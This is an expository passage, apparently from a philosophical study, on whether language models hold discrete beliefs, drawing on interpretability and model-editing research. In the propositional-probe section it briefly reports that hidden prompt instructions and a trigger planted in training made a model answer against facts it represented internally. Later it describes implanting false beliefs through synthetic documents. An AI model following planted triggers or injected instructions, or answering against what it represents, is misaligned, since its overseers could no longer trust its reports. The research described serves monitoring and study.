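Three features show what sharing costs. Suppose that a network encodes rain, wind and fog along three directions of length one in a plane, each at 120 degrees to the other two:

rain = (1, 0)

wind = (−1/2, √3/2)

fog = (−1/2, −√3/2)

To read a feature, we measure how far the activation vector reaches along its direction and treat anything below zero as zero.

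| Features active | Activation vector | Readouts for rain, wind, fog | After the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Rain | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Rain and wind | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the interference is negative, so the cut-off removes it. When two are active, the readouts still show which ones, but at half their real strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel out, so the vector is the same as when none is active.

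If later layers receive only this vector, they can't respond differently to a clear day and a storm with rain, wind and fog. The distinction is lost to the network as well as to the interpreter, and no probe of this vector could recover it.

The example also shows how sharing limits functional discreteness. When only rain is represented, adding the direction for wind halves the readout for rain, and then adding the direction for fog reduces it to zero. If these states were beliefs, acquiring the belief about fog would make the network lose its beliefs about rain and wind.

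This happens less often when the features are rare. If each of the three is independently active on 1% of inputs, all three occur together on one input in a million, compared with one in eight if each is active half the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. The same reasoning suggests that a model can safely encode thousands of obscure facts along overlapping directions as long as any given text involves only a few of them.

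### Sparse autoencoders

We knew the three directions in the example, but in a real model researchers have to find them, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network trained to rebuild the first network's activation vectors. It has many more units than the vectors have dimensions, but it is trained to use only a few units to rebuild each vector. The units are called latents, and the full set is called a dictionary. Researchers hope that each latent will stand for one feature.

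Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard equations. For an activation vector x, an encoder computes the strength of each latent, and a decoder turns these strengths back into a vector:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ removes negative values and keeps most latents at zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, and the b terms are constants. Training minimises

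|x − x̂|² + λS(f)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector. S(f) is a penalty that grows as more latents become active, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose an autoencoder has three latents whose directions are those for rain, wind and fog. It has no bias terms and sets negative activations to zero. Given the rain vector (1, 0), it activates only the rain latent and rebuilds the vector exactly. Given the vector for rain and wind together, it activates two latents at 0.5 each and produces (0.25, 0.43), which has half the correct length. Doubling the output would correct this error but make the output for rain alone twice as long as it should be.

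*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported latents that were easier to interpret, and closer to one meaning each, than what comparable methods produced. It also described the ambition of listing all of a model's features, which might guarantee that the model will not engage in dangerous behaviour such as deception. A complete and unique list would also help the one-to-one view by settling which states to count.

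### Whether the dictionary is unique

Leask and colleagues tested this by training eight autoencoders on the same layer of the language model GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. They then added latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. If a latent improved the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, it supplied information that the smaller dictionary had missed. They found that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. For example, the dictionary of 1,536 latents has one for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary of 768 has nothing similar.

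Larger dictionaries have a different problem, in that they can merge separate features into one latent. If a network encodes three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary needs six latents, one for each feature, and activates two of them for each picture, such as "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, and activate only "blue square". Training favours the second arrangement because it penalises active latents, even though the network has no separate feature for blue squares.

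Researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents that a first one had found in GPT-2. It described each direction as a combination of about four simpler ones on average. The latent for Albert Einstein was split into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini chose the matching latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the latent for Einstein may contain something that this list leaves out.

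Even if a very large dictionary had a latent for "Paris is in France", that would not be enough to show that the network has a separate state for that belief, as the one-to-one view requires. If the directions for Paris and France are often active together, the penalty alone could produce such a latent, just as it produces one for blue squares. We would need other evidence that the network treats the combination as a unit.

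Dictionaries of the same size also differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They matched the latents of the two autoencoders as well as possible and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions were similar enough. For Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared. For Llama 3 8B, 30% of about 131,000 latents were shared. Across nine runs on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the latents in a given dictionary appeared in no other.

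Many of the unmatched latents had clear meanings, so they were not all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest available partner in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. A researcher who trained only that other autoencoder would have missed the legal feature.

Earlier work had reported better agreement across seeds, and *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) described its training runs as robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference partly to the earlier studies' use of smaller dictionaries and an older kind of autoencoder. In their own tests, the older autoencoder was also more stable, longer training improved agreement, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Making dictionaries bigger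 is therefore unlikely to produce a single correct list of features.

More recent work makes the disagreement look less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in an independent run. The stable latents contributed most to reconstructing the activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text, but together they picked out subspaces that did reappear.

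If a network encodes wind direction as a point in a plane, one autoencoder might describe the plane with north–south and east–west axes, and another with axes turned by 40 degrees. Their latents would differ even though the plane is the same, and there is no fact about which axes the network "really" has. This suggests that an interpreter should sometimes count subspaces instead of directions, as with the transformers that kept a separate subspace for each process. A good reconstruction doesn't show which units to count, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise warns that functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

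### Why a list of concepts is not enough

Even a perfect dictionary of interpretable features would not be enough to identify a network's propositional attitudes. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, but believing something involves more than having a concept present. Chalmers therefore distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which identifies the concepts a system is using, from propositional interpretability, which identifies its propositional attitudes. Most work with autoencoders is conceptual.

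"Alice admires Bob" and "Bob admires Alice" involve the same three concepts, so a list of active latents could be identical for both. The activation vector could also be identical if the network only adds up the directions for the parts. For example, if Alice is (1, 2) and Bob is (3, 1), their sum is (4, 3) whoever admires whom. Fodor and Pylyshyn raised the same objection to representing "John loves Mary" only by active units for John, loving and Mary. Any network that can tell the two sentences apart must somehow bind each person to a role.

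### Smolensky's tensor products

Smolensky published a general solution in 1990. The network has one vector for each thing and another for each role, and it binds a thing to a role by multiplying every number in the thing's vector by every number in the role's vector. The result is the tensor product of the two vectors, and a sum of such products represents a whole proposition.

Let the role of admirer be (1, 1) and the role of admired be (1, −1). Then "Alice admires Bob" has these parts:

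Alice as admirer: (1 × 1, 1 × 1, 2 × 1, 2 × 1) = (1, 1, 2, 2)

Bob as admired: (3 × 1, 3 × −1, 1 × 1, 1 × −1) = (3, −3, 1, −1)

Their sum is (4, −2, 3, 1). For "Bob admires Alice", the same procedure gives (3, 3, 1, 1) + (1, −1, 2, −2) = (4, 2, 3, −1), so the two propositions now have different vectors.

We can also recover the admirer from the vector by multiplying each pair of numbers by the role vector (1, 1), adding the products, and dividing by 2. For (4, −2, 3, 1), this gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, or (1, 2), the vector for Alice. All four units carry information about both people, yet we can still tell exactly who admires whom.

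The method needs long vectors, because the length of the combined vector is the length of the thing's vector times the length of the role's. With 5,000 numbers for each thing and ten for each role, a proposition would take 50,000. If one proposition is part of another, as in "Carol believes that Alice admires Bob", the network has to multiply the length again.

Confusion also returns when one vector has to hold several propositions. If we add the vectors for "Alice admires Bob" and "Carol admires Dan", the admirer role contains Alice plus Carol and the admired role contains Bob plus Dan. "Alice admires Dan" and "Carol admires Bob" would give the same total. A network could avoid this by keeping the propositions in different places, or by marking who admires whom.

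### Binding vectors

Large language models seem to use such marks. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts about where people live. In one, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, a model has to connect Bob with Thailand, not France. It can't get this pairing from its weights, because only the text provides it.

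Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model gives each pair of a person and a country a tag, which it adds to the activations for both members. The activations at "Alice" are roughly a vector for Alice plus a tag for the first pair, and those at "France" are roughly a vector for France plus a matching tag. When someone asks about Alice, the model selects the country whose tag matches hers.

They estimated the difference between two tags because they couldn't observe a tag directly. They subtracted the activations for a country in the first pair from those for a country in the second, and averaged the result over 500 texts. This should cancel out the particular countries and leave the difference between the tags. Adding this difference to the activations for "France" and subtracting it from those for "Thailand" should swap the tags without changing the countries. The table gives the accuracy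 of Meta's LLaMA 30B after this change, counting an answer as correct if it fits the original text.

| Tags exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Between the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Between the people | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of tags made the model answer as if Alice lived in the capital of Thailand and Bob in the capital of France. Swapping both sets restored the original answers. Random vectors of the same length had no such effect.

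The tags were also fairly general. When the researchers replaced the tags in texts with three pairs, accuracy was 0.88 with tags estimated from the original task, 0.80 with tags from a task about fruit, and 0.71 with tags from one about coloured shapes, where guessing would give 0.33. The mechanism appeared in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, but in one question-answering task the model bound things together differently.

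This is quite unlike a tensor product, because the model adds vectors, whereas Smolensky multiplies them. Addition works only because the people and countries appear at different positions in the text. If the model added everything into one vector, that vector would contain two people, two countries and all the tags, but wouldn't show which tag belonged to which person or country.

The best candidate for the state that carries the proposition that Alice lives in Paris is the pair of vectors at "Alice" and "France", together with the fact that their tags match. Neither vector seems to carry the proposition alone. This combined state is definite, and it can be changed separately from the others. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations for one person's country with those for a new country, the answer about that person changed and the answer about the other person didn't, whereas exchanging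 tags changes two propositions at once.

Feng and Steinhardt write that a model "believes" a text when it answers questions in a way that is consistent with the text, but they use the word as shorthand and don't claim that models have beliefs as humans do.

### Propositional probes

If a model tags its concepts in this way, a probe can use the tags to read whole propositions. Researchers had already tried to decode propositions from activations. For example, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes probes that picked out a beaker's final contents from all the possible contents, using the activations at the words that first described the beaker. But this method needs a vector for each candidate proposition, and the number of candidates grows quickly.

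Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built propositions out of their parts. For example, with 100 names and 100 countries, there are 10,000 propositions about who lives where, but only 200 names and countries to recognise. The researchers read activations at layer 20 of a 40-layer version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights.

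One method starts by training separate probes for names, countries, occupations and foods. Each probe has one direction per value, which is the average activation for that value minus the average over all values in the group. The probe outputs a value only if the activations at a word reach far enough along that value's direction. A second tool measures how closely the tags of two words match. For each country, occupation or food in the text, a short algorithm chooses the name whose tag matches best and outputs a proposition, such as that Alice lives in Laos.

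Each test text described two people and contained six propositions. The researchers trained the probes on simple sentences made from a template, then tested them on short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same kind of facts, and on Spanish translations of those stories. They scored the results with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of propositions in both the output and the correct list by the number in either. If the probes output six propositions and five are correct, the score is 5/7, or about 0.71. On the stories and translations, the probes scored within 10% of asking the model directly.

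When hidden instructions in the prompt, a trigger planted during training, or gender stereotypes led the model to answer wrongly, the decoded propositions matched the text better than the model's answers did. This suggests that the model represented the facts correctly but its answers did not reflect them.

The probes are limited because they infer the relation from the kind of thing they find. A name and a country, for example, always yield "lives in". This works when people only live in countries, work in jobs and like foods. It can't distinguish "Alice admires Bob" from "Bob admires Alice", because both are names and a matching tag would show only that they belong together. Feng and colleagues list the binding of things to roles, and changes over time, as topics for further work.

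The algorithm also mishandles negation, because it outputs a proposition for every country it detects. Given "Alice does not live in Laos", it would report that she lives there, as long as the probes recognised "Alice" and "Laos". A truth direction marks only the kind of attitude, whereas these probes identify a content but do not show whether the model accepts it.

### Retrieving a bound fact

Texts with two people may also give too simple a picture of binding. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied lists of up to twenty pairs or groups and found that models use three mechanisms to retrieve a fact from them. The positional mechanism finds the pair by its place in the list. The lexical mechanism finds the pair that contains the word in the question. The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to the answer itself.

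The researchers tested these possibilities with two texts. In the first, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers took the activations at the last word of the second text, before the model had retrieved its answer, and inserted them into the model's run on the first. If the inserted activations mean "the second pair", the model should now answer "jam". If they mean "whatever goes with Ann", it should answer "ale", and if they point to "pie", it should answer "pie".

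All three effects occurred. In a version of Gemma 2 with two billion weights, the positional mechanism worked well for the first and last groups in a list of twenty. In the middle of the list, its effect tended to spread to neighbouring groups and it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, so the model relied more on the other two mechanisms. A formula that combined all three predicted the model's probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula with only an exact position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from giving every item the same probability. The same pattern appeared in nine models with up to 72 billion weights.

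A transformer needs the reflexive mechanism because attention can only draw on earlier words. In "Tim loves tea", the activations at "tea" can include information about Tim, but those at "Tim" can't include information about tea. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore can't find "Tim" by looking for information about tea there, and needs another way to get a pointer to "Tim". Leaving the reflexive term out of the formula lowered the fit to 0.69 when the answer came first in its group, but only to 0.92 when it came last.

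So several states can help to carry one fact, as in the many-to-one pattern. An experimenter who disabled one mechanism and saw no change in the answer might wrongly conclude that it had played no part. Stich raised the same difficulty about Clouseau's two reasons, and the remedy is again to hold the other routes fixed. The positional signal also produces interference between neighbouring facts that doesn't come from overlapping directions for their concepts. In a long list, what a model "believes" about Joe may depend partly on the entries next to his.

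### Whether the network uses the whole proposition

Propositions can share components and still be distinct, just as the words "ten" and "net" share letters but are easy to tell apart. A thousand propositions may share one direction that represents Alice without any of them being vague, much as Fodor's inner sentences share symbols. Superposition adds a risk of confusion, but mostly when many features are active together.

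However, a printed word already has its letters in order, whereas the propositional probes need a few lines of the researchers' code to assemble the components into a proposition. If the model never does anything similar, then we can construct "Alice lives in Laos" from its states, but the model may not represent that proposition.

The evidence on this is mixed. The model uses the parts and the tags, because changing them changes its answers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also report earlier findings that models gather information about a whole group at its last word. The vector at "tea" would then carry information about both Tim and tea, which is close to having the proposition in one place. But to answer a question, the model only has to go from "Tim" to a pointer and from there to "tea", which doesn't require a state that means that Tim loves tea.

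Larger units are even less certain. In the Othello network, one vector carries the whole board. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) looked for a similar record of all the boxes in Llama 3.1 70B, using texts about objects that move between boxes. Its probes found no consistent record in the activations at the final word. The model may store information about each box where the text mentions that box, and combine this information only when a question requires it.

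Finding a combination of features in a model's activations wouldn't show that the model uses it. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, concerns directions that show whether exactly one of two unrelated features is present. One suggestion there is that early layers compute many combinations in advance because they lack information about which ones later layers will need. Most of these combinations might never affect the output. A probe could then detect "either it is raining or the text is in Spanish, but not both" in a model that never uses that combination.

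A better test would cover several uses of the same proposition. Suppose we swap the tags in a text so that the model's output places Alice in Peru instead of Laos. We could then ask which language she probably hears in the street, what time it is where she lives when it is noon in London, and which airport she should fly home to. If all the answers change together, the model has something that works as the belief that Alice lives in Peru, even if it consists of matching tags on two distant words. If only the answer to "Where does Alice live?" changes, the swap has altered a lookup, and the other answers must depend on something else.

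## Stored beliefs and the weights

A model knows where Alice lives only while it is processing the text about her, but it can use its belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris in any text. Activations do not carry over between texts, so the weights must store this belief, as Chalmers suggests for dispositional attitudes generally. The belief might be stored in its own weights or spread across weights that also store many other beliefs. To find out, researchers have traced which activations matter when a model recalls a fact, then tried to edit the weights that produce them.

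### Causal tracing

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes the vector at each token separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find which of these parts matter for a given fact. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, they used this method by adding random noise to the initial vectors of the tower's name. They then restored one original vector at a time, at a single token and layer, and measured how far the probability of "Paris" recovered. Suppose that probability is 0.9 in the normal run and 0.1 in the noisy one, and restoring the vector at "Tower" in some middle layer raises it to 0.5. The noise lowered the probability by 0.8, and restoring this one vector recovers 0.4, or half the loss.

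Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the MLPs contributed up to 6.6 points and attention 1.6. The researchers concluded that the middle MLPs take in a representation of the subject and output learned information about it, which attention later copies to the end of the sentence.

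If this is right, the vector at "Tower" carries many beliefs about the tower at once, which is a one-to-many pattern. The model hasn't yet processed the words "is in" at that point, so it can't select the tower's location over its material or designer. But tracing identifies activations, and the weights behind them could still be separate for each fact.

### Rewriting one fact

To test the weights, Meng and colleagues developed an edit called ROME (rank-one model editing). They treat one matrix in an MLP, W, as a memory. A vector k that represents the subject serves as the key, and the output Wk is what the memory returns. They first search for an output v that would make the model answer "Rome", and then change W so that k produces v. If k has length one, the simplest such change is

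W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ

The expression in brackets is the desired change in the output. Multiplying it by kᵀ writes the change into the matrix for the key k. But it also affects every other key k′ that isn't at right angles to k, whose output changes by

(v − Wk)(k · k′)

The dot product k · k′ is the sum of the products of the two keys' corresponding entries. If both keys have length one and their dot product is 0.3, 30 per cent of the change to the output for k also appears in the output for k′.

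For example, suppose the first number in the output raises the probability of "Paris" and the second raises the probability of "Rome". The edit must change the output for the Eiffel Tower from (2, 0) to (0, 2), a change of (−2, 2). The table uses invented dot products to show how the edit affects the outputs for other subjects.

| Subject | Dot product with the Eiffel Tower's key | Output before | Output after |
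|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Notre-Dame | 0.6 | (2, 0) | (0.8, 1.2) |
| Louvre | 0.3 | (2, 0) | (1.4, 0.6) |
| Sorbonne | 0 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

The edit also makes the model place Notre-Dame in Rome. The model still places the Louvre in Paris, but by a smaller margin, and a second edit of the same kind could change that.

As in the two-weight memory, functional discreteness depends on how much the keys overlap. The belief about the Eiffel Tower is fully separate from the one about the Sorbonne and mostly separate from the one about the Louvre. As with superposition, a model that stores facts about more subjects than its keys have dimensions can't keep all the keys at right angles to one another. ROME reduces an edit's effect on other beliefs by using C⁻¹k, suitably scaled, in place of k in the term it adds to W. The matrix C records the directions in which keys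 from ordinary text tend to lie, and using C⁻¹ steers the edit away from those directions.

In practice, editing one fact had little effect on similar facts. Meng and colleagues made 2,000 separate edits to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. The new answer became more probable than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects, where the original answer was still correct, that answer was the more probable one in 83.0% of cases before the edits and 78.9% afterwards. Ordinary training on the new fact reduced this figure to 10.3%. On the project's web page, Meng and colleagues describe a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked about travelling to the tower from Berlin, the model also answered as if the tower were in Rome.

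This is probably the best evidence that a single stored belief can be changed on its own. But it shows only that researchers can write a new fact into one matrix, and the old fact may have been stored elsewhere.

### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested 652 facts that GPT-J knew and found that edits did not work best where tracing located the fact. They should have if tracing finds where a fact is stored. ROME worked almost perfectly at every layer they tried except the last, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and using other editing methods, but the tracing results explained at most a further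 3.2% of the variation.

Meng and colleagues reported that edits generalise best in the middle layers, where tracing effects are also largest. But they compared averages over many facts, and Hase and colleagues found that the match disappears when they considered each fact separately.

Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the model stored the original fact. The edited model may have kept its belief about Paris and acquired a stronger state that favours Rome.

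### Several components, one answer

One state can outweigh another because a transformer adds up the outputs of its parts. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) used this addition to measure how much each part contributes to an answer. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, and prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of".

Researchers found four kinds of contribution to a model's answer when it completes a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads respond to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome", even if those words don't fit the rest of the prompt. Others respond to "country of" and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject. A third group of heads does both, and the MLPs also raise the scores of many words of the right kind. Suppose the first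 group adds 2 points each to "Italy" and "Rome", and the second adds 2 points each to "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then has the highest score, with 4 points, although either group alone would have left it tied with another word.

This is a many-to-one pattern, since several states together produce one recalled fact. However, the heads that respond only to "country of" would promote the same countries if the prompt were about the Taj Mahal, so they can't encode a belief about the Colosseum. The heads that promote Italy because of the Colosseum get their information from the vectors for its name. So although recall involves many components, the fact might still come from a single store in earlier layers.

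### Implications and reversals

Someone who comes to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome also comes to believe that Rome has the Eiffel Tower. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their edits don't work this way. They would need one edit for "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and another for "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle".

*But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested the Eiffel Tower edit mostly on GPT-2. When the prompt named the tower, the model placed it in Rome. When the prompt started from Rome and didn't name the tower, the model wrote about the Colosseum, as it would have without the edit. When the prompt started from Paris, the model could still place the tower there. Another edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, but the model still answered "French" when the prompt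 described her by one of her films.

The post also describes edits that went too far. After an edit to what cheese is made from, the answer for "fromage" (French for cheese) stayed the same, while the probabilities for cheddar, feta and gouda shifted. This is unsurprising given the arithmetic of a rank-one edit, which spreads a change to subjects with similar keys, because key similarity is a poor guide to what follows from a fact. Notre-Dame may have a key close to the Eiffel Tower's, but moving the tower to Rome implies nothing about Notre-Dame. The move does have implications for which city is best for a tourist who wants to climb the tower, even if the key for "best city" is at right angles to the tower's key.

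Newer methods have reduced unwanted changes to other facts more than they have improved the updating of facts that follow from the edit. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), methods that edit weights averaged below 50% on RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether an edit carries over to related facts. *SUIT* (2025) compares three methods on 100 edits from this benchmark. AlphaEdit, one of the more recent, scored 100% both on prompts that used another name for the subject and on preserving other facts. It scored only 21% on facts that follow logically from the edit, and the best of the three scored 26%.

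### Later evidence about storage

Most of these experiments used models with at most six billion weights, which is very small by current standards. Work from 2025 and 2026 also counts against the idea that each fact has one location. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that different weights support the same fact in different tasks. It also cites work from 2025 in which models stored several copies of each newly trained fact in different layers and used them for different kinds of multi-step reasoning. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) makes a similar claim in its title.

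If one set of weights lets a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" and another lets it use the location to plan a trip, what we call one belief may be two dispositions that usually agree. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found a comparable split between recalling a fact and recognising it as correct. Models acquire the two abilities at different points in training, in a consistent order, so at some stage a model can do one but not the other, and there is no simple answer to whether it believes the fact. The paper also still cites as established the finding that models fine-tuned (trained further) on "A is B" don't learn "B is A".

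Newer evidence also points to very local states. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes "entity cells", single neurons that respond to one person or place. When the researchers reversed the effect of such a neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, the model became much worse at recalling facts about that subject but could still write fluently and recall facts about other subjects. The effect was weaker in other model families. Even where the effect is strong, the neuron isn't a state for one belief, because suppressing a cell for Paris would impair the belief that Paris is in France along with many other beliefs about the city. The cell seems to work more like a key for retrieving facts than a stored fact, and it is an extreme case of the one-to-many pattern.

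It can also be unclear whether a model has lost a belief. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained a model on one fact after another until it could no longer answer questions about some of the earlier ones. For forgotten facts that the model had learned from repeated statements, a sentence stating the fact kept about 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. Often the model answered with the newest fact instead. The old fact seems to have remained in the weights while the newer one replaced it in the model's answers. Whether the model still believes the old fact depends on whether believing something requires being able to use it.

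### Beliefs implanted by training

In synthetic document finetuning, researchers train a model on many texts that present a false claim as true, instead of rewriting a chosen matrix. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this method with AlphaEdit and with putting the claim in the prompt. One of the false claims was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, and the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with ordinary web text.

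They tested 24 false claims of varying plausibility and used several methods to measure how deeply the model believed each one. They checked whether the model used the claim by giving it tasks where the claim mattered but the question didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what bakeries spend on maintenance. They checked whether the belief would survive a challenge by telling the model that its training had included something false and asking it to reason from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

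AlphaEdit did badly on most of these tests, often changing one aspect of the claim without the rest. Prompted models did well on the practical tasks but often gave up the claim when challenged. Models trained on documents used the claim and usually defended it, and asking a reasoning model to think for longer made little difference. The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

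The internal evidence was also mixed. Slocum and colleagues trained ordinary truth probes on general knowledge and applied them to the implanted claims. After either prompting or training on documents, the probes mostly classified the false claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. They are a poor measure of stored belief because they did not distinguish firmly held claims from those the model drops under pressure. This fits the earlier evidence that truth directions may mark what is true according to the text.

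In a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and searched for any direction that separated false claims from true ones across subjects. These probes identified most of the false claims, but they couldn't distinguish the most plausible ones the model had learned from documents from genuine knowledge. Slocum and colleagues point out that a detectable difference doesn't prove disbelief, since the probes may respond to quirks of the artificial documents, such as their frequent use of words that express surprise.

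The comparison was uneven, so AlphaEdit's poor results don't show that local edits can't produce deep beliefs. The documents came from a description several paragraphs long, with supporting evidence and likely consequences, while AlphaEdit received the same material as separate one-sentence facts. The number of documents may matter too. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model to accept whatever facts its prompt listed, using 200 to 500 documents per fact. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but when repeatedly challenged, the model still abandoned the facts more easily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

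The success of training on documents fits poorly with the one-to-one view. The implanted beliefs that behaved most like real ones came with a supporting story, so the training changed a cluster of beliefs by adjusting weights throughout the model. This shows that a false belief can become part of a network's picture of the world, but not that the belief has its own computational state.

### What would count as changing one belief

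A test of whether an edit changes a single belief should allow other beliefs to change if they depend on the edited one. A rational person who changes one belief will change others too, so if the test required everything else to stay the same, a perfect edit would leave the model irrational.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, made this precise for an artificial world in which a person's place of education affects their likely occupation. An ideal observer calculates

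p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school)

where the sum covers all the schools the person might have attended. Suppose that 60% of graduates from school A become architects, compared with 10% from school B, and the observer is 90% sure that Arthur Green went to A and otherwise thinks he went to B. The probability that he is an architect is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55. If the observer then learns that Green almost certainly went to B, and gives this a probability of 0.95, the result is 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.125.

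Two of the observer's credences have changed, but in a reasonable sense the observer has revised only one belief. The new evidence changed the credence about Green's school, and the new credence about his occupation followed from that and the unchanged figures for each school's graduates. This suggests a workable definition, on which an edit changes one belief if the other changes are exactly those that follow from the new belief and the beliefs the edit left alone.

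Existing edits fail this test. Hase and colleagues trained a small transformer on text about their artificial world and then edited single facts. The model learned every edited fact, and its answers about other people hardly changed. But when an edit should also have changed a related fact about the same person, the model gave the right new answer only 1% of the time. It seems to have stored occupations as separate facts rather than deriving them from schools.

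However, the ideal observer may be too strict a standard. It infers occupations only from schools, whereas the model's training text also stated people's occupations directly. If you have read many times that someone is a film producer, you might reasonably still believe it after learning that she went to a different university. The model also had only 83 million weights, and the researchers accept that a larger one might do better.

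Outside an artificial world, it's often unclear which other beliefs should change when one is edited. Hase and colleagues give the example of learning that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. The two men could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and the new fact alone doesn't determine which. The right response depends on what the model already believes, which most editing experiments don't check.

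The edit that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome has the same problem. The tower could be in Rome because workers took it apart and moved it, or because Gustave Eiffel built it there. Someone could train one copy of a model on each story and leave the rest of the training unchanged. Both copies should then give Rome as the tower's current location, but only the first should still place the tower at the Paris exhibition of 1889.

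## When one state supports rival readings

The two stories about the Eiffel Tower have different consequences, so further questions could show which one a model has learned. But some disagreements about a model's attitudes may remain however many questions researchers ask. Even if researchers knew every feature of a network and what each one does, two interpreters might ascribe incompatible beliefs to the network that fit these facts equally well.

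When one state supports rival readings, interpreters disagree about which belief the network has, and there may be no fact that makes either of them right. This differs from the case where beliefs merely share components, because there it is still definite which beliefs the network has.

### Indeterminacy in Quine, Davidson and Lewis

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language who say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but "undetached part of a rabbit" fits just as well, because the two always appear together. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same", and an unusual translation of that phrase can make "undetached part of a rabbit" fit the speakers' answers too. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

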